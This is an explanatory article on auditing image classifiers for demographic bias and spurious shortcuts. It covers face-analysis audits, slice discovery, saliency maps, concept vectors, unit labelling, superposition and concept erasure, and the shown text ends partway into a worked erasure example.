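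Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the benchmark but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each service's errors. The paper's error rates fit the share of each group that the service misclassified, although the paper defines error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, the share of wrong answers among all faces given a particular label. The column labels for positive predictive value and true positive rate appear to be swapped, so false positive rates taken directly from the published tables may be wrong.

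### How many people does an audit need?

The last step is to state how uncertain the results are. Suppose a model makes no errors on 50 people. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this is

(1 − p)⁵⁰

which equals 5% when p is about 5.8%. The auditor can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above roughly 6%. A quick approximation for n people without an error is 3/n, so it takes about 300 people to bring the limit down to 1%.

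In *Gender Shades*, the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap between skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and skin types varied widely. All three services classified every lighter-skinned woman correctly, but there were only about 27 of them, so the true error rate could have been as high as 10.5%. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the roughly 154 darker-skinned women, which is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 31%. Even the low end of that range is well above 10.5%.

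An auditor needs larger groups to detect smaller gaps in error rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 430 people in each group.

### What the vendors did next

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 on the three original services and added two others, from Amazon and the smaller company Kairos.

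| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* in their announcements. Reducing the errors for darker-skinned women also lowered the overall error rate, so on this benchmark the companies did not have to trade one group's accuracy for another's.

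The companies' statements suggested that they had used more diverse data for the new versions, but none disclosed enough to show whether it had fine-tuned the old network or trained a new one. The companies did not have the benchmark, but the paper gave enough detail for them to build something similar, so some of the gain may be specific to portraits of this kind. The follow-up also left out faces that a service failed to detect, which would understate the errors of a service that often missed darker faces.

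Amazon and Kairos had the same kind of problem six months after the first results became public. Their products had not been measured earlier, so nobody can tell how much they had improved by then. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that being named in an audit caused the other companies to improve. It is much stronger evidence that customers cannot assume a well-publicised bias has disappeared from a competing product. Progress on one task does not carry over to another, either. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When the algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

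### A newer benchmark

IBM also responded to *Gender Shades* by collecting a more diverse set of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without the consent of the people pictured. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI set out to avoid this when they built FHIBE, described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and territories. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so annotators did not have to guess these from the photographs.

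The photographs cost nearly $308,500, partly because the team collected 28,703 and kept only about a third. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000 or so. The total comes to about $74 per published photograph, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

Even so, dividing its people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin type produces 1,234 groups, with a median of only nine images each. A model that makes no errors on nine independent images could still have a true error rate of 28%. Xiang and colleagues therefore compared only groups with at least ten people when they looked for the largest differences. They also corrected for the number of comparisons. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor should expect about two false alarms from a perfectly fair model. Dividing the 5% threshold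 by the number of pairs avoids most of these, but it makes real differences in small groups harder to detect.

Across eight tasks, such as finding faces or outlining people, models more often did worst on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But individual models varied. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst on a group of European men. An audit of one model is therefore poor evidence of another's biases, even when both do the same task.

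Two audits of the same kind of model can disagree. Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, an older benchmark. Xiang and colleagues traced much of this to pose and to how much of the body was visible. For one detector, they found no significant difference between skin tones in photographs that showed most of the body, although this set was smaller, which makes a difference harder to detect. An auditor with only group labels might have blamed skin tone for errors that depended on pose.

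Similar detail can help developers choose a repair. Face-matching systems were less accurate for women, which Xiang and colleagues attributed to women's hairstyles varying more between photographs. A developer could therefore train the model to match faces despite changes of hairstyle, instead of simply collecting more pictures of women. FHIBE's subjects are usually closer to the camera and the centre of the picture than people in pictures from the web, and many models performed better on it than on older benchmarks. Error rates may well be higher in ordinary use than on FHIBE.

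### Grouping the mistakes

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a bias that demographic labels would not have revealed. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. The models often made mistakes on X-rays without drains, so they could miss patients who had not yet received treatment.

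Slice discovery looks for unlabelled groups like this one automatically. A slice is a set of examples that share some characteristic, and the aim is to find slices where the model makes unusually many mistakes. Domino starts by converting each test picture into an embedding with a separate network, such as CLIP, that can also compute comparable embeddings for text. It then sorts the pictures into slices by both their appearance and the model's answers. Roughly, it measures how well a picture fits a slice by multiplying

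slice's share of all pictures × closeness of embedding × (share with the same correct label × share with the same prediction)^γ

where both shares in the brackets refer to pictures within that slice. The setting γ controls the balance. At zero, Domino groups pictures by appearance alone. A very high value groups them by type of mistake, even if they have nothing else in common. In between, it might put together pictures of empty sky that the model has labelled "bird".

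Finally, Domino describes the slice in words. It averages the embeddings of the slice's pictures, subtracts the average for their most common class, and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known weakness, involving photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the weakness in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photographs, its first choice of phrase was correct for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of weakness. However, for weaknesses caused by a spurious correlation in photographs, Domino's way of sorting did worse than a much simpler method that only separated true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

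Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the problems that were certainly there, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. CLIP may also represent some groups poorly because of its own training data, and Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that a search based on it might miss those groups.

People can also misread the slices that such methods find. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a user study, found that different people formed different hypotheses about a model's weakness from the same slice. Even when a description matched most of the pictures in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all pictures of that kind. For example, 30 of the 40 mistakes in a slice might show snow. If the test set contains 1,000 snowy pictures and the model is right on the other 970, its error rate on snow is only 3%, which could be better than its average. To test a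 hypothesis, the auditor has to collect new pictures that fit the description and measure the error rate on them, as in an ordinary audit.

### Training on parts of the picture that should not help

Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, searched for cues in the data instead of in a model's mistakes. They took 13 widely used sets of cancer images and cut 20-by-20-pixel squares from the four corners and the centre of every image. In a photograph of a mole, the corners usually show only ordinary skin. They trained four common networks on these squares, with the original diagnoses as labels.

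If a square of an image contains no medical information, a network that sees only that square should predict the diagnosis no better than chance. A higher score would mean that something else, such as the lighting or the camera, reveals the diagnosis. People may be unable to see such a cue. Saleknia and Sabokrou used computer-generated pictures with no meaningful content to show that networks can even learn from the traces left by resizing.

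On DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 skin images, all four networks scored 93.42% on squares from each of the four corners, close to the 94% to 95% they scored on the full pictures. Okonoda and colleagues compared this with a chance level of 50%, which is correct only when the two diagnoses are equally common. Most likely, the networks gave the more common diagnosis every time, since four networks are unlikely to get identical scores on four sets of squares by reading subtle cues.

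Okonoda and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with equal numbers of images in each class. This should have removed the problem, but the numbers of test images seem to have remained unequal in at least one case. On PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images, the InceptionV3 network scored 81.36% on three of the five sets of squares. Its other published figures match those of a network that gives every picture the same answer and is right 81.36% of the time.

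On BreakHis, a set of breast tissue images, most networks scored between 70% and 80% on the squares in the balanced experiment. But the squares still show tissue, and its colour or texture could contain real medical information. The 7,909 images also came from only 82 patients, so unless the researchers kept all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, a network could have recognised slides from patients it was trained on. On ISIC-2019, a large set of skin images, the balanced scores were close to chance.

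The test would be more convincing with a fairer comparison, such as the score from always giving the most common answer. Even then, a high score would show only that the dataset contains a usable cue, which a deployed network trained on full pictures may not rely on. An auditor can check by covering or replacing the backgrounds of full pictures and seeing whether the network's answers change.

### Following the network's corrections

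An auditor who has the network's weights can ask what would have made the network answer correctly. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to search for spurious cues. The search requires the correct answers for the test pictures but no group labels.

For each class, their program collects the pictures that the network assigned to that class and cuts them into patches. It records how the network's later layers respond to each patch and looks for about ten recurring patterns, called concepts. It then represents each response as a weighted sum of these concepts, with no negative weights. In a bird classifier, one concept might correspond to feathers and another to waves.

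The program then takes the pictures that the network got wrong and calculates how its responses would have to change to make the right answer more likely. This uses the same kind of gradient calculation as training, but it alters the responses to one picture and leaves the weights alone. For a given class, each concept gets a score:

score = ½ × (net share of false negatives where it appears + net share of false positives where it disappears)

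Suppose the network mislabels 40 waterbirds as landbirds and 50 landbirds as waterbirds. The waves concept is present in 4 of the 40 waterbird pictures before the correction and 32 after it, a net increase of 28/40 = 0.70. It is present in 45 of the 50 landbird pictures before the correction and 15 after it, a net decrease of 30/50 = 0.60. The score is 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues chose after looking at datasets with known biases.

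The method assumes that the network still detects the bird's features when it misclassifies a waterbird, and that the expected background is usually what is missing. This may be wrong when the bird is small or partly hidden. The assumption worked well on the Waterbirds dataset, where background made up more than 80% of the pixels, on average, in the patches that most strongly activated the high-scoring concepts.

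On CelebA, the method should have found the known shortcut from gender to hair colour, but the concepts it selected were only weakly related to gender. Their average correlation with gender was 0.16, against 0.12 for the other concepts. The patches seemed to show the length and shape of people's hair. This could be a related shortcut that nobody had labelled, but the result also suggests that the method struggles with attributes spread over a whole face. A person still has to look at the patches and decide what they mean.

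The search also needs enough mistakes. If 1% of 1,000 test pictures go against a spurious correlation, only ten are useful to the search. If none do, the network may not make any mistakes that reveal the bias.

### Why biased data alone cannot settle the question

A larger sample does not always help, because the same data can be consistent with two opposite explanations. Imagine 1,000 pictures labelled "yes" or "no", in which a program has found two useful features, A and B:

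| Does A match the label? | Does B match the label? | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 900 |
| Yes | No | 50 |
| No | Yes | 50 |

Each feature predicts the label 95% of the time. Suppose A is the bird and B is the background. B is the spurious feature if the labels are meant to record the type of bird, but A is spurious if they are meant to record the type of landscape. Swapping the names A and B leaves the table unchanged, so a program cannot determine from the table which feature is spurious. Any rule that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other, even with a million more pictures in the same proportions.

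In Waterbirds the background is a less reliable guide to the label than the bird, so a program could treat the less reliable feature as spurious. This rule depends on accurate labels, because in a badly mislabelled class a background could predict the recorded label better than the animal does. A program could instead treat the feature that a network learns more easily as spurious, but this too can be wrong. Both rules are assumptions about the world that the programmer has added to the data.

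When features A and B match the label equally well in the original data, data from a second source can help show which is the shortcut. If A still matches the label in 95% of the second source's pictures but B matches it in only 50%, B is more likely to be the shortcut. This test requires a second source that doesn't share the bias. If two hospitals both put metal tokens in the scans of their sickest patients, the token would look like a reliable sign of disease in both sets of scans. A radiologist could dismiss the token as irrelevant without any more data.

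An auditor can also test for bias by editing pictures, for example by moving the same bird from water to land. If the model's answer changes, the model is relying on the background. But the auditor has to judge whether the edit left the correct answer unchanged. A model in use will often receive pictures from new hospitals, cameras and landscapes anyway. Comparing its accuracy across these sources can reveal bias, if somebody records where each picture came from and establishes the right answer.

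## Can anyone see where the bias sits inside the network?

An auditor can edit pictures to show that a network relies on the background, but a developer who wants to repair the network also wants to know which part of it is responsible. Researchers have built several tools for examining a network's internal responses, but locating a bias with them is difficult because a network may detect a cue without using it, or use it through many parts at once.

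### What the tools take in and give out

In the table, a unit is one filter together with the grid of responses it produces.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The network, one picture and one possible answer | A number for each pixel, shown as a heat map |
| Concept activation vector | Pictures with and without a concept, and one layer of the network | A direction in that layer's responses, and a score for how often moving along it favours a given answer |
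| Unit labelling | Pictures with outlines around objects, parts and materials | A label for each unit, such as "snow" or "tree" |
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer's responses to many pictures | A longer list of features, few of them active in any one picture |

Much of this output shows only association. For example, a label may mean only that a unit tends to respond when there is snow in the picture. Showing that a unit causes a bias requires two experiments. The first changes the picture and measures the unit's response, which shows what the unit reacts to. The second changes the unit's response and measures the network's answer, which shows whether the answer depends on the unit. A unit is responsible for a bias only if both experiments find an effect.

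The simplest saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the score for an answer would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. This is causal information, but it covers only one picture and very small changes. Other versions hide parts of the picture and measure how the score changes, or use the responses of a late layer.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps reveal a shortcut. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs using pictures with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They trained a second group of networks with the watermark on half the dogs and half the cats, which made it useless as a clue, and a third group without watermarks. The networks trained on the lopsided data clearly used the watermark, since their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the same imbalance but 0.79 when the watermark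 was equally common on cats and dogs.

All five saliency methods tested gave the watermark about twice the average importance, whichever data the network had learned from. Whether the test picture had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance a map gave that area. Whether the watermarks in the training data were spread unevenly or evenly accounted for only 2% or 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge filter, which does not use the network. A saliency map can therefore draw attention to a suspicious mark, but it would probably highlight the mark even if the network had learned no shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that groups the maps of many pictures to find the different strategies a network uses. SpRAy may have the same weakness, because pictures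 with a watermark could form a group whether or not the network relies on the watermark.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a map can warn a doctor that a particular diagnosis is wrong. They checked 303,768 decisions by a convolutional network and as many by a transformer, using X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Combining this measure with the model's own confidence never raised the AUC for detecting wrong answers by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, maps that concentrated more on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital and fewer in Hanoi, so a warning system tuned in one place would have misled doctors in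 the other.

### Testing for a named concept

A concept activation vector lets the user ask about something specific, such as water. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a set of pictures that show the concept and a set of random ones. They train a linear classifier to separate the network's responses to the two sets, and take the direction at right angles to the boundary between them. This direction is the vector, v. For each picture of a given class, they then compute

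sensitivity = (gradient of the class score) · v

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose a layer has two responses. If the gradient of the "waterbird" score is (0.5, −0.2) and the vector for water is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards "water" would raise the "waterbird" score. The final score, called TCAV, is the fraction of waterbird pictures with positive sensitivity, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. TCAV ignores the size of each sensitivity, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

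Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if the concept is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep the result only if the scores consistently differ from 0.5. In widely used image classifiers, they found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

The vector alone shows only an association, because it means just that a classifier can separate the two sets of responses. The sensitivity adds evidence that moving the responses in that direction would change the answer. But if all the user's water pictures are also blue, the direction may represent blue as much as water.

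Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures with captions, removing the captions to find out what the networks used. TCAV's results closely matched what they found. They also showed saliency maps for the same networks to 50 people, who correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

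### Labelling the units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a method that labels units automatically, so the user doesn't have to choose a concept in advance. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied it to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For each unit, their program finds the areas in the test pictures where the response is in its top 1%. It compares these areas with the outlines of 1,825 concepts, using the formula

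overlap = (area where the unit responds and the concept appears) ÷ (area where at least one of these is true)

The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest overlap, even if that overlap is low. One unit labelled "airplane" had an overlap of 9%. If its active area were the same size as the total area of the aeroplanes, only about a sixth of each would coincide. Even so, the unit's response distinguished aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

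These labels are only associations, so the researchers tested for cause by setting the responses of chosen units to zero. When they switched off the 20 of 512 units in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for ski resorts, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

This is strong evidence that the network recognises ski resorts mainly through a few units. But the researchers chose those units for their effect on the answer, not for their labels. The four most important ones responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. So the experiment does not show that switching off every unit labelled "snow" would remove the network's use of snow and nothing else.

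### Why one unit rarely holds one concept

Single units are a reasonable place to start looking. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) found that single units match human concepts better than random mixtures of units do. But several units can match the same concept, as several did for aeroplanes in VGG-16, and one unit can respond to several unrelated things.

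Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's responses. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store more features if their directions overlap. They trained small networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were often present together, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

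A simpler case shows what this means for anyone trying to remove a feature. Suppose two units store three features as arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.866)
C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The first unit's response changes with all three features, so no single label describes it. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two responses by the matching entries of that feature's arrow and adds the products. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The next layer replaces negative values with zero, so the reading is correct. If A and B are both present, the two responses are (0.5, 0.866), and the next layer reads each feature at half its true strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and all three readings are zero. The arrangement works well only when the features rarely occur together.

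Now suppose A represents a lake in the background, and a developer deletes its direction by setting the first response to zero. The lake disappears, but the other two features change as well:

B = (0, 0.866)
C = (0, −0.866)

The squared lengths of the vectors for B and C fall from 1 to 0.75, and the two vectors now point in exactly opposite directions. A picture with both B and C used to produce (−1, 0), from which the next layer could read each feature at half strength. It now produces (0, 0), the same as a picture with neither.

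Deleting one direction removes a share of another feature's squared length equal to the squared cosine of the angle between them. At 120 degrees, the cosine is −0.5, so the share is 25%. In a layer with 2,048 responses, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the loss would be around 0.05%. But training does not place features at random, and some may lie much closer together. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how closely their small networks resemble real ones.

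A unit that responds to several features doesn't prove that those features overlap, either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features at right angles can also be spread over several units. For example, two features represented by the arrows (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) each use both units, but a developer could delete one feature without affecting the other.

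### Can a sparse autoencoder separate the features?

Sparse autoencoders try to recover the separate features from a layer's mixed responses. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) uses a common version to study a model that looks for hazards on building sites. If h is the list of responses to one picture, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W(h − b) + c)
ĥ = Vz + b

W and V are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of offsets. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. In that study, z was four times as long as h, and k was 32. With the same settings, an embedding of 2,048 numbers would give 8,192 possible features, with at most 32 active in each picture. Someone then has to examine the pictures that activate a feature and decide what it represents.

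A good reconstruction does not prove that the network uses these features. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that split one feature into several. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A convincing description of a feature is therefore evidence only of an association. To show that the network relies on a feature, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on the answer.

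### When the user does not know what to look for

A developer with a biased model often doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks they had deliberately made biased. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. In the training images of one class, they added a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or blurred the background.

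To confirm the bias, they added the artefact to pictures that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as biased if more than 85% of its answers switched to the linked class, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every artefact and class. This check directly measures the artefact's effect on the network's answers without looking inside the network, but it requires knowing the artefact.

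Adebayo and colleagues then tried three families of explanation: saliency maps, concept activation vectors, and rankings of the training pictures that most influenced an answer. When the researchers knew which artefact to test for, saliency maps and concept vectors could detect a tag or a stripe but struggled with the blur. Saliency maps also tended to highlight a tag in clean networks that did not use it, which fits the later watermark results. Concept vectors gave fewer false alarms.

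When the user does not know the artefact and the available pictures don't contain it, the bias has to show up in explanations of ordinary pictures. The researchers compared these explanations from biased and clean networks, and found no reliable sign of the bias. Their results for saliency maps are hard to interpret, however. On hand X-rays, the simplest maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, but maps from two clean networks might differ just as much.

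The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible artefacts. The table gives the median scores.

| Explanation shown | Biased model, not told | Biased model, told | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told |
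|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept vectors | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the biased model, but no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the group that saw concept vectors clearly rejected it. People who saw influential training pictures gave the biased and clean models the same median rating, so the pictures did not help them tell the two apart.

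### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain evidence of a bias even if people overlook it. For each artefact, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean networks from different random starting points. They then trained a separate classifier to recognise biased networks from their explanations, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 60. If this classifier does no better than chance (50%), the explanations probably contain no useful information about the bias.

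On pictures of simple flat shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps and 80% to 89% with influential training pictures. On computer-generated pictures of solid objects, its accuracy with saliency maps was 99% to 100%. It still scored at least 98% when the maps came from pictures that neither showed the artefact nor belonged to the linked class, even though people could see nothing unusual in those maps. The objection to the similarity scores doesn't apply here, because many networks of each kind were trained and the classifier had to find differences that held across random starting points.

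This is only a partial reply, because the classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the bias it was meant to detect. Whoever built the detector knew the cue, even though a person looking at the maps did not. A developer with one suspect network and no idea of the cue would not have such networks to learn from. The pictures were also far simpler than X-rays or photographs of birds. The result is a good reason to develop automatic ways of reading explanations, but it does not justify showing people heat maps and hoping they notice a problem.

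### Which layers are responsible?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the bias in whole blocks of layers instead of single units. They divided three convolutional networks and one transformer into six blocks each, with the last layer as the sixth. They trained some blocks on skewed pictures and others on clean ones, then measured the error rate on clean test pictures.

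On one version of Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% when trained entirely on clean pictures and 18.2% when trained on strongly skewed ones. Training the last layer on clean pictures and the earlier layers on skewed ones avoided about two-thirds of the extra errors. Training the last layer on skewed pictures and the earlier layers on clean ones avoided almost all of them.

These shares add up to far more than 100%, so it makes little sense to split the harm between the last layer and the earlier ones. The earlier layers make the background easy to use, the last layer relies on it, and most of the harm requires both. But the experiment trained the blocks together, so it does not show what would happen if a developer replaced part of a finished network.

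The effect was spread unevenly across blocks, and no single block accounted for all of it in any of the networks. In ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, one block accounted for 76% of one measure of the bias when the cue was a digit printed in the corner. The location also depended on the cue. In ResNet-18, the printed digit had its largest effect in the fourth block, while the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA had its largest in the fifth. A developer therefore can't assume that a layer found responsible in one network will be responsible in another.

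*SpurAudio* (2026), by contrast, reports that in two convolutional networks that classify sounds, classifiers attached to the first layer already did worse when the background noise changed. In one network, the drop was 5% to 10% at every layer tested. Information about the background is therefore available from the first layer, but this doesn't show that the first layer causes most of the final errors. In the Waterbirds ResNet-18, the first block accounted for only about 7% of the effect attributed to the features.

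Researchers have also traced groups of connected features in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recovered known spurious features in seven ImageNet classes, including graffiti in pictures of freight cars. Changing these features reduced the network's reliance on them with little loss of overall accuracy, which is evidence that they causally affect its predictions. But earlier work had already identified the classes, so this was not a search for an unknown bias. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches for spurious features automatically in a similar network, without human labels. It defines them as features that the model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in an unbiased environment, so someone still has to decide what counts as an unbiased environment.

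### An attention head that responds to text on X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a part of a transformer network, ViT-Base/16, that appeared to read the text in the corners of chest X-rays. The network cuts each picture into 196 patches, and its 144 attention heads control how information moves between them. Each head gives the patches weights that determine how much they contribute to the summary the network uses to compute its answer. Convolutional networks like those in the bird experiments have no such heads, so the result may not apply to them.

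The network was originally trained on ImageNet, not on X-rays. On the first X-ray the researchers examined, the tenth head in layer 8 gave 34.6% of its weight to one patch of corner text. An even spread would have given each patch about 0.5%. They then ran 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection through the network and compared the head's average weight on nine patches in the top left corner with its average weight on 36 patches in the centre. In 123 of the X-rays, or 62%, the average for the corner patches was more than twice that for the centre patches. In these 123, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's weight on average, so the first X-ray was an extreme case.

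To test what the head was responding to, the researchers painted over the corner with texture resembling the surrounding tissue. The weight on the lungs rose by an average of 52% in the 123 affected pictures and did not rise in the others. This is good evidence that something in the corner caused the head's response. The cause may have been contrast rather than text, because the head also responded to a plain grey square in the same place. The researchers found similar behaviour in 79% of 200 X-rays from another collection, and in heads of two other transformers.

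They then switched off the head in a transformer that someone else had fine-tuned to diagnose chest conditions. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the pictures with corner text and 5.2% of the others. In a second fine-tuned classifier, only one of the 200 answers changed. Switching off three heads in the first classifier changed 9.8% of the answers on pictures with corner text and 11.7% on the others. Neither experiment showed an effect specific to the pictures with corner text.

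Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the signal redundantly, so other parts compensate when the heads are turned off. But the results would look the same if the diagnoses had never depended on the text. They argue that painting over the corner rules out a weak signal, but that test shows that the corner affects the head without showing whether the diagnosis depends on it.

Removing the text from the pictures could help distinguish between the two explanations. If many parts of the network used the text, painting over it would affect all of them at once and change diagnoses mainly in the affected pictures. If the diagnoses did not depend on the text, there would be no such difference. The researchers had the painted-over pictures, but they measured only the original network's attention and did not run the pictures through the fine-tuned classifiers.

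The experiment with three heads doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers chose the two extra heads because these concentrated on few patches, but they didn't show that either responded to corner text. They also didn't report where the heads attended in the fine-tuned classifiers. The sample was small too, with 123 affected pictures and 77 others. Switching off the first head could have changed the diagnosis about six percentage points more often for affected pictures than for the others, and the test would not have reliably detected it. Redundancy remains possible, but the evidence fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the diagnoses didn't depend on the text.

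The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning would change the head's behaviour. They trained all 12 layers on 200 X-rays for 15 passes. The share of affected pictures rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, and 121 of the original 123 (98.4%) were still affected. Training only the last two layers and the classifier left 122 of those 123 affected.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour, because the text helps predict the diagnosis in the training data. An increase from 123 to 125 pictures is too small to support this, and the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The evidence that the behaviour persists is stronger, although 200 pictures is very little data for fine-tuning. Persistence also fits the simpler explanation that the head has little influence on the diagnosis, since training changes a head only insofar as doing so lowers the loss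 and would leave such a head much as it was.

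## Can the bias be cut out of a trained network?

A developer may hope to remove a bias from a trained network without retraining it. Since a bias rarely sits in one identifiable place, researchers have tried removing it from the embeddings, the responses to each picture, whole units and individual weights. Most of these methods help in tests, but removing information about an attribute can also make a model's errors less equal.

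### Erasing an attribute from the embeddings

Concept erasure changes embeddings so that a given class of predictors can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them. The developer leaves the network's weights unchanged and either adds a small calculation between the embedding and the last layer or applies it to stored embeddings before sharing them.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, introduced a widely used method called least-squares concept erasure. It replaces each embedding x with

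r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts that part and leaves the rest. With two groups, the formula usually simplifies to

r(x) = x − s(x) × d, where s(x) = [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] ÷ [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here d is the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, and Σ is a table of how much each entry of the embeddings varies and how the entries vary together. The number s(x) is a linear estimate of how far an embedding lies towards one group, and LEACE moves the embedding back by that amount.

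After this step, every group has the same average embedding. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear predictor of the group can then achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The proof covers every convex loss, meaning one for which the loss at an average prediction is never higher than the average of the separate losses. Replacing each embedding with its group's average therefore can't raise a linear predictor's average loss. Because the group averages are equal, the predictor then gives everyone the same answer, so it does no better than the best constant guess. Of all the linear edits that make the group averages equal, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance.

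The developer needs group labels to calculate d and the correlations, but not to process new pictures. The guarantee is exact only for the embeddings used in that calculation.

A small example shows how much can remain. Suppose two groups of equal size have embeddings with two entries:

| Group | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Half of group A | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Other half of group A | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
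| Group B | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

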